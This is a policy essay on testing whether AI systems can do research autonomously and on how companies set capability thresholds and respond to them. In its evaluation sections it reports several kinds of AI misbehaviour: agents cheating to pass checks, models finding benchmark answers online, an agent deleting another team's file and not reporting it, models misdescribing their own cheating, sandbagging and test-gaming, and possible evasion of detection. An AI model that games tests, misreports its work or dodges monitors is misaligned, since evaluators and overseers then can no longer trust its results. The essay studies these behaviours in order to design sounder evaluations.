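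When each project takes weeks, evaluators can save time by running many copies of the system at once, but this doesn't save money, and experts still need days to grade each paper. A test of 20 projects is a reasonable compromise. Fifteen successes would support a success rate above 50 per cent, which is enough for a warning, and a system with a true rate of 80 per cent would complete at least 15 projects four times in five. Supporting a rate above 80 per cent would require a system to complete all 20.

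Twenty projects are too few to show that a system rarely presents bad results as sound. Even if it never does so in the test, it could still do so in as many as 14 per cent of projects. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent would take 59 projects with no such failure.

These calculations assume that one project's outcome doesn't affect another's, which may be false if agents share notes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on tasks where an agent could cheat to pass an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents with this experience cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. Evaluators should therefore start every project with a fresh copy of the system that can't read the other copies' files.

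Similar projects also tend to succeed or fail together. If outcomes within each kind of project have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 projects, five from each of four kinds, provide only as much information as about 7 independent projects (20/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7).

A good average can hide a complete failure in one part of the domain. If five kinds of project are equally common, a system that always succeeds at four and never at the fifth averages 80 per cent. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) therefore scores each family of tasks separately and reports the share of families in which the system reaches a set standard. Chojecki's minimum of five tasks per family is sensible, but five successes in five tasks support a success rate of only 55 per cent. Supporting a rate of 80 per cent in each of five families would take 70 projects without a failure.

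### How a failure can look like a success

Larger samples don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an unintended solution undermines a test even if the model breaks no explicit rule.

A system can pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's o3 was asked to fix a bug in a software library and instead downloaded a later version that already contained the fix. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Blocking internet access would prevent this but would also make normal research impossible,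 so evaluators should instead use questions whose answers nobody has published.

Developers may also report only their successes, a bias that METR (2026) notes in accounts of AI's contributions to research. Suppose a developer runs the 20-project test on 20 versions of a scaffold, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent. Each version has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching 15 successes. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 34 per cent. To prevent selective reporting, developers should register every attempt before it starts and count abandoned attempts as failures.

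Human help is harder to detect afterwards if nobody recorded it. In 2025, the company Intology reported that a leading conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its research system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. Without an intervention log, outsiders can't tell whether those people corrected the formatting or fixed serious flaws in the argument.

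Cheating can greatly inflate a result. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models passed an average of 41.5 per cent of cybersecurity tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating.

The security company Gray Swan has since published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The last column of the table assumes that an agent would cheat at the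 same rate in each of 20 research projects.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% |

The order of the leading models is uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A research project also lasts longer than most tasks and offers more chances to cheat. So even the models with the lowest rates need an audit. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan's figures can't rule this out for the newer models.

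Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not enough. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. Asking agents about their cheating afterwards is also unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

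A better safeguard is to have software flag suspicious steps in the full record and have people check those steps along with a random sample of the rest. Evaluators should also try to break their own scoring before the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist for this, based on eight flaws that recur in tests of agents.

A write-up can mislead even without cheating. In InnovationEval, agents presented random variation as progress. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best AI checkers of policy studies caught 99 per cent of errors by July, up from about 30 per cent eighteen months earlier. However, the 99 per cent figure comes from tests with single errors, and the study measured false alarms with an older model. A checker that reads only the paper can't tell whether an experiment took place,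 so an auditor should trace every important number to the logs.

### How a capable system can look incapable

A failed test is weak evidence if the system never had a fair chance.

| Reason for the failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Weak scaffold | Let the developer tune the scaffold on practice projects, and repeat some failures with a different one |
| Small budget | Ask experts what each project needs, and repeat some failures with twice as much |
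| Outdated model | Attach the model's name and an expiry date to the result, and keep spare projects for its successor |
| Deliberate underperformance | Compare the result with the same system's success in ordinary work |

Lee and colleagues asked the scientist behind each paper what computing power the project needed. They gave six of the projects a machine with eight powerful AI chips, while the other nine needed only ordinary processors. They also relaunched agents that stopped early. These steps make it harder to blame the failures on the test.

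Developers sometimes restrict what a public model will do, so evaluators also need an unrestricted version. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for this kind of testing.

Evidence about deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is thin. Forkast, a news site, describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation company Apollo Research. The model tried to game the test, but in about 70 per cent of samples it misidentified what the test measured, so its strategies didn't work. A model that identified this more accurately might succeed. Comparing test results with ordinary work would help to reveal sandbagging, because a system is less likely to underperform when it doesn't detect a test.

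### A protocol for the three-month project

Here is how an evaluator could test whether a system can do projects like the three-month machine-learning study, with the strict criterion for autonomy.

1. An independent auditor collects briefs for projects that several laboratories started in the past year, including those they abandoned. Published papers would be a biased source because they mostly come from projects that worked.
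2. The auditor sorts the briefs into four fields, such as training data and model evaluation, and draws five at random from each. A brief gives only an area and a budget, for example "find ways to train models on less text".
3. Before the test, the auditor publishes the pass mark and a digital fingerprint of the list, which would reveal any later change to it.
4. The developer freezes the model and scaffold. Every project starts with a fresh copy, the published literature, standard software and a fixed amount of computing.
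5. The auditor logs everything people do during the run. A hint, a rescue or a choice between drafts makes the project a failure.
6. For five of the projects, teams of three experienced researchers get the same brief, the same computing and three months.
7. An editor puts all the papers into one format, and three experts grade them without knowing who wrote which. They judge whether the question was worth the cost and whether the evidence answers it. Other specialists then check the code and logs.
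8. An outside team spends a week trying to use each result on fresh data. If it can't reproduce the main finding, the project fails.
9. The auditor adds up the full cost, including failed runs and checking, and publishes every result.
10. A year later, the auditor looks for serious errors that have come to light, which can turn a success into a failure, and for use by other researchers. Wide use is further evidence of value, but a lack of it doesn't count against the system.

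Five human teams are too few to measure the human success rate precisely. They mainly show whether the projects are feasible and give the graders human work to compare with the system's. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and a human team would probably have exposed it. If only three of the five teams pass, a pass mark of 15 out of 20 requires a higher success rate from the system than the human teams achieved.

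At the prices used earlier, 20 attempts would cost $1.8 million and five human teams about $1.1 million. Grading and attempts at reuse might add $400,000, bringing the total to about $3.3 million, not including computing for the experiments. That is a lot for a university, but not for a company where some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

Suppose the system completes 16 of the 20 projects, including every project in three fields but only one in the fourth. It has completed a cycle, and its average success rate is very likely above 50 per cent. But it hasn't shown that it can work across the domain, and a laboratory should not rely on it in the fourth field.

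### Changes for mathematics and laboratory science

In mathematics, proof-checking software makes checking easy enough that evaluators could test hundreds of problems instead of 20. They also don't need a matched human team for a famous open problem, because generations of mathematicians have already tried to solve it.

Solving a famous problem can support the claim that a system has completed a full cycle once, but such problems are far from typical. An auditor could sample more typical work by giving the system recent papers in one area and asking it to find and prove a result worth publishing. The system might still take a correct proof from an obscure earlier paper, so specialists would have to search the literature.

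Tests in laboratory science are harder to run at scale, because copies of a system can't all use one microscope at once and cells grow no faster when an AI runs the experiment. If each project takes six months and five laboratories each do four in a row, a 20-project test takes two years, by which time the model will be long out of date. Evaluators may have to settle for five projects, which would support a weaker claim even if all five succeeded.

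People may also have to carry out the experiments, which need not count as help if technicians follow the system's written instructions exactly. But a technician who dilutes a solution that is ten times too strong, without reporting it, has rescued the project, so the log should include every departure from the instructions. A second laboratory should then repeat the main experiment.

To get faster results, evaluators could use completed but unpublished experiments. The system would choose which experiment to try, and the evaluators would reveal the result. This would test how well the system chooses experiments and analyzes results, but not whether it can do the physical work. It would also cover only experiments that people had already thought of.

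### Who should judge

A developer has a stake in whether its system is judged to have crossed the threshold, and an outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

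An evaluator's funding can also create a conflict of interest. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts, but according to Faisal, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Government institutes don't need the developers' business, but they may need their cooperation, and a government may prefer a verdict that suits its policy.

Every judge faces such pressures, so it makes sense to divide the work. The auditor who draws the sample of projects shouldn't grade them, and the developer should neither choose nor pay the auditor directly. Sceptics and believers in rapid AI progress should agree on the pass mark before anyone sees a result, and both groups should supply graders. The developer could remove trade secrets from the published report, but the auditor should state what kind of information was removed and whether the verdict depends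 on it.

### Whether proof would come too late

Under a strict standard, evaluators might not be able to confirm that a system had crossed the threshold until after the crossing had affected events. Recruiting the human teams, waiting three months for their papers and grading everything might take five months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best systems would have horizons about 2.6 times as long by then. Meanwhile, a company could have used the tested system to build its successor.

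Waiting for visible effects would be worse because, as METR points out, even an acceleration in capabilities progress is a lagging measure. Evaluators can also do much of the slow work early. If the auditor draws the projects in advance and the human teams finish before the next model exists, evaluators need to wait only for the agents and the graders before reaching a verdict on that model.

A smaller test may be enough for an early warning. Three successes in three sampled projects support a true success rate above 58 per cent at 80 per cent confidence. A system with a true rate of 30 per cent would succeed on all three only about 3 per cent of the time, so false alarms from luck would be rare. Leaks and hidden help distort a short test as much as a long one, so an evaluator short of time should reduce the number of projects before dropping the log, the unpublished questions or the independent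 auditor.

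## Using thresholds in planning

A test result is useful to a planner only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. A plan built on a functional threshold therefore has a trigger, which starts the main response, and a warning level, an easier milestone that systems should reach first. It also sets an action for each level and names someone who must decide whether a system has reached it. Here is an invented plan for an AI company that wants safeguards in place before its systems can do research alone.

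| Level | Evidence | Action fixed beforehand | Who makes the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A 50 per cent time horizon of 100 hours on software tasks | Start building safeguards that take a year, such as stronger protection against theft of the model | Head of security |
| Warning | Three successes in three sampled research projects | Start the 20-project test and log everything agents do inside the company | Chief scientist |
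| Trigger | Fifteen successes in 20 projects | Keep the system out of research on new models until the safeguards pass an outside check | A board committee, on the auditor's finding |

The plan should also keep the system out of research by default if the committee hasn't decided within 14 days of the auditor's finding. Without that rule, delaying the decision has the same effect as choosing to do nothing, but nobody has to defend the choice.

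Sarma and colleagues advise basing security measures on what AI systems can do, while changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects such as lost jobs. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict without first agreeing on how likely it is.

They also suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. That trigger is hard to apply because the percentage depends on how people count tasks. Their trigger about software projects lasting several weeks is clearer but doesn't specify how much help is allowed. In Redwood Research's tests, agents did months' worth of software work with occasional reminders, so two officials could disagree about whether systems have already met this trigger.

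### How early the warning must come

Recent models succeed roughly half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Suppose a planner expects serious consequences once models succeed as often on 1,000-hour tasks, each about six months of one person's work. That is a 25-fold increase in task length, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach that level about 17 months after November 2026, in April 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, they would take about 32 months, until the summer of 2029.

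A safeguard that takes two years to build would be ready eight months early at the slower pace. At the faster pace it would be seven months late, even if work started immediately. The warning level has to be low enough to leave time for the work:

> warning level = trigger level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

| Time needed to build the safeguard | Warning level at 3.6 months per doubling | Warning level at 7 months per doubling |
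|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 315 hours | 550 hours |
| 12 months | 100 hours | 305 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 93 hours |
| 36 months | 1 hour | 28 hours |

The best models passed 10 hours in early 2026, which at the faster pace was the time to start a two-year safeguard. Lead time also includes the time to measure the system and make the decision. If those take three months, a one-year safeguard needs 15 months of lead time, and its warning level at the faster pace falls from 100 hours to 56.

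A planner who assumes the faster pace may pay for a safeguard 15 months before anyone needs it, while one who assumes the slower pace may not have it when a system crosses the threshold. For most security work, it is better to risk spending too early.

The 17-month estimate assumes that the doubling time stays constant, although AI may speed up its own development. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the wait would be 14 months, and if each took 10 per cent longer, it would be 20. The starting point is also uncertain. The wait would be 21 months from the low estimate of 17 hours and 12 months from the high estimate of 92 hours.

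The estimate also uses a 50 per cent success rate. Requiring 80 per cent would add about eight months at the faster pace, assuming the same relation between task length and success. METR's figures are for public models, so a company's unreleased systems could reach the threshold sooner. The trend was measured mostly on tasks that software can check, so it may not hold for a full cycle of research.

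### When to act before proof

A planner can miss a threshold crossing and leave people unprepared, or raise a false alarm and make them pay for protection they don't need yet. Suppose stronger security costs $20 million and would prevent 80 per cent of the $500 million loss from an unprepared crossing.

| | The system has crossed the threshold | It hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $120 million: the security, plus the loss it fails to prevent | $20 million: a false alarm |
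| Wait for proof | $500 million: a missed crossing | Nothing |

Acting is cheaper on average if the probability of a crossing is above 5 per cent, which is the $20 million cost of acting divided by the $400 million loss it would prevent. For a halt to training that cost $320 million and prevented the same loss, the probability would have to be above 80 per cent, so evidence that justifies the first action may not justify a halt.

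Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system can complete 80 per cent of research projects, and a 90 per cent chance that it can complete 30 per cent. Even before any test, the 10 per cent chance of a crossing is high enough to justify the security. Three successes in three projects would raise the chance to 68 per cent, which is still too low to justify the halt. Fifteen successes in 20 would raise it above 99 per cent.

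Acting before there is proof is right when the burden of acting is small compared with the loss it prevents, or when waiting for proof would use up the time needed to act. Toner and colleagues warn that extreme acceleration in AI research may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, so a rule requiring proof could mean never acting in time.

This method is weak because nobody knows how large the loss would be. If it were $50 billion instead of $500 million, a probability of 0.05 per cent would justify the security, and almost any fear would be enough. The table also leaves out the harm from false alarms. People who have prepared for several crossings that didn't happen may ignore the next warning. A planner should therefore begin with steps that are useful anyway, such as better logs, and reserve halts for strong evidence.

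### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with thresholds for AI research. The definitions below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective from July), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Type |
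|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 | Functional |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Overall AI capabilities advance at double the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and further acceleration seems likely | Effect |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Speed-up |
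| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Functional or effect |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Functional |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Effect |

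Meeting either of Anthropic's tests is enough to reach the threshold. The acceleration test requires progress at twice the pace the company would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If more computing and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective in that year.

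The policies don't specify much of the evidence they require. Anthropic writes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will rely on. Its staff draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. OpenAI's framework combines automated tests with closer study by experts, and an internal safety group then advises the company's leaders. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds, meant to flag a model before it reaches one of the levels above. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to the separate warning level in the invented plan.

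In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the substitution threshold. It later judged Claude Mythos 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and reached much the same conclusion about Opus 5.5. METR's estimate of a doubled pace and Anthropic's share-sale filing both indicate that the acceleration test is much closer to being met.

OpenAI judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 was below High, but that model is several generations old. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 resembles the assistant described in the High level, though an intern who needs clearly specified tasks is less useful than a mid-career engineer. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds, called critical capability levels, as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about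 31 per cent that Google will report a crossing before the end of 2027. Google has since released another model, Gemini 4 Neon.

Anthropic's substitution test and Google's automation level are the most functional thresholds, because they specify a domain and a cost. Neither sets a success rate or a limit on human help. Google's wording is also ambiguous, since automating "any team" could mean one team or every team. OpenAI's High level is the least functional, because it measures speed-up.

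Thresholds based on effects can miss a change in what AI systems can do. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count as crossing its threshold, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The reasoning is that a steady trend gives less cause to expect runaway progress. But suppose a chip shortage halved the pace of research and AI systems brought it back to its earlier level. Progress would look normal while AI did much of the work, and only a functional test would detect the change.

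Even the functional thresholds come late for a planner who needs time to prepare. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. The full-cycle test would work as an earlier threshold, because a system that completed 16 of 20 three-month projects could still be unable to replace a whole research staff. It would give Anthropic's substitution threshold the warning level it lacks.

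### Anthropic's February 2026 decision

A trigger also needs an action that will actually follow. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

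Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them, which left the company in a "zone of ambiguity" and made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. For example, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without their help. The new policy adds that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.

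Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

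Neither situation is likely in a close race, since the companies are often only months apart and each knows little about the others' safeguards. Crossing the threshold has one consequence regardless of rivals. If Anthropic significantly redacts the model's public risk report, outside reviewers must examine a fuller version. Anthropic can also pause voluntarily in any other case.

Critics of the change have a good point, because a threshold without a fixed action is mostly a reporting rule. Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses is also reasonable, but it doesn't apply to every safeguard. A company can log its agents' work or keep a new model out of some research for two weeks and still compete, so it could firmly commit to those steps and leave only the pause conditional.

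### Delays and waiting periods

If a safeguard will be late, people can also try to delay the crossing of the threshold. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines this "pacing" as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

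On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models.

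The AI Futures Project modelled how much time these steps would gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, kept up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

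The model's median estimate is that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement, but even one several times longer would gain little time for a safeguard that takes a year. The pretraining delay could still be useful because its stated purpose was to secure one particular AI model, and six weeks may be enough for some of that work.

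A functional criterion would have made the delay easier to judge. Anthropic said that it required a higher standard of alignment and security, but outsiders don't know what would meet that standard. A public version of the standard could specify the attacks that the security must withstand and the tests the next model must pass before training resumes. With these functional tests of the safeguards, the delay could end when the work was done instead of on a set date.

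The waiting period has a similar gap, because "advances the frontier" is vague. Anthropic could apply the wait to any system that completes more of a fixed set of research projects than its predecessor. Agents in the shadow evaluations had six days for each project, so a 14-day wait would leave time to run three projects at once and about a week to grade them. A test with 20 projects and an attempt to reuse every result would need closer to the 60 to 90 days that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes for future legislation.

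The AI Futures Project wants a longer wait and would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than set rules based on capability thresholds. Computing limits slow research even if every test fails to detect that a system has crossed a threshold. A functional trigger could still determine when the limits become stricter.

### Limits based on perplexity

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's own figures.

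Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower values meaning better predictions. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that comes next, its loss for that piece is −ln(*p*). Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. Under the proposal, each company would promise not to go below a set perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

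Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that it misses much of what makes models capable, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. He also argues that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

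The objections are strong. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning and a better scaffold to produce an agent that completes far more research projects. A functional test covers the whole system, so it would include those gains. It would also be easier to connect to a particular danger, since nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes able to do research on its own.

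Perplexity still has the advantage that a company can measure it during pretraining, before there is a finished agent to test. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee also considers it much better than counting compute alone, because it reflects gains in efficiency. It would probably be best to use perplexity as a warning level and completed work as the trigger. A model with unusually low perplexity would then undergo functional tests before its developer used it in research.

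OpenAI's proposal also makes progress depend on human oversight, which needs its own measure. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight people achieve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee agents, along with the share of research that AI performs and how computing power is divided. A functional milestone for oversight might require monitors to catch 95 per cent of the serious errors that testers hide in agents' work. If agents improved and monitors caught a smaller share of these errors, a company would have reason to slow down even if the agents had crossed no capability threshold.

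### A ban on precursor traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Acting on precursors makes sense, because a ban that waited for superintelligence would come too late. But weak systems can share traits with dangerous ones. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, it would ban systems that don't pose the danger it is meant to prevent.

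A functional criterion would tie the ban to what a system can do, but a developer may have to build the system to find out whether it meets the criterion. Legislators could avoid this problem by banning a use instead, for example by forbidding companies from letting AI systems design and train a successor without human approval at specified stages. An inspector could check compliance from logs without measuring the system's intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority, and this wording would suit that ban better than a list of traits.

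### Whether thresholds can bind anyone

Thresholds can be useful in planning even if progress is gradual, which critics say makes any line arbitrary. Rivers rise gradually too, but officials order evacuations at a set height because a household can't partly evacuate. When an action can be taken by degrees, the plan can have several levels, each with a modest response. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from writing code for filtering data to AI systems building their successors alone, but he still wants "a principled way to draw a line" between the extremes.

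Gradual progress makes it hard to say when a system has reached a level. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In such cases, a sensible rule is to apply the less burdensome safeguards once the company can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic says it has done this in cases of doubt. The rule would be too strict for a halt, which should require positive evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

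A second criticism is that companies judge themselves. The people who make the final decision also run a business that gains from continuing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy.

Companies reply that outsiders now see much more of their work. Anthropic gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and its policy requires that external reviewers have no financial interest in the company. A separate trust must approve the reviewers. These are improvements, but reviewers can only criticise a decision, not overrule it. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei also proposes that governments be able to block training or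 deployment that poses an unacceptable risk.

The criticism that thresholds get rewritten is the hardest to answer. Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level was for systems that could fully automate entry-level research work. The February 2026 rewrite came two weeks after the company's remark about Opus 4.6, and the current policy has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic revised the wording again in April and July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

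Some of these changes were improvements. The February wording, for example, could have meant either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are very different. Anthropic also publishes old versions of the policy and lists the changes, so outsiders can check them. If a policy could not be corrected, planners would have to act on definitions that everyone knew were wrong.

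Publishing a change to a threshold doesn't show whether a model that would have crossed the old version falls short of the new one. A company that rewrites a threshold should report its next few models under both versions and explain any difference in the results. It should also keep taking any action the old version required until an outside reviewer accepts the change. If Anthropic had kept reporting on the entry-level threshold, readers would know whether any of its later models had crossed it.
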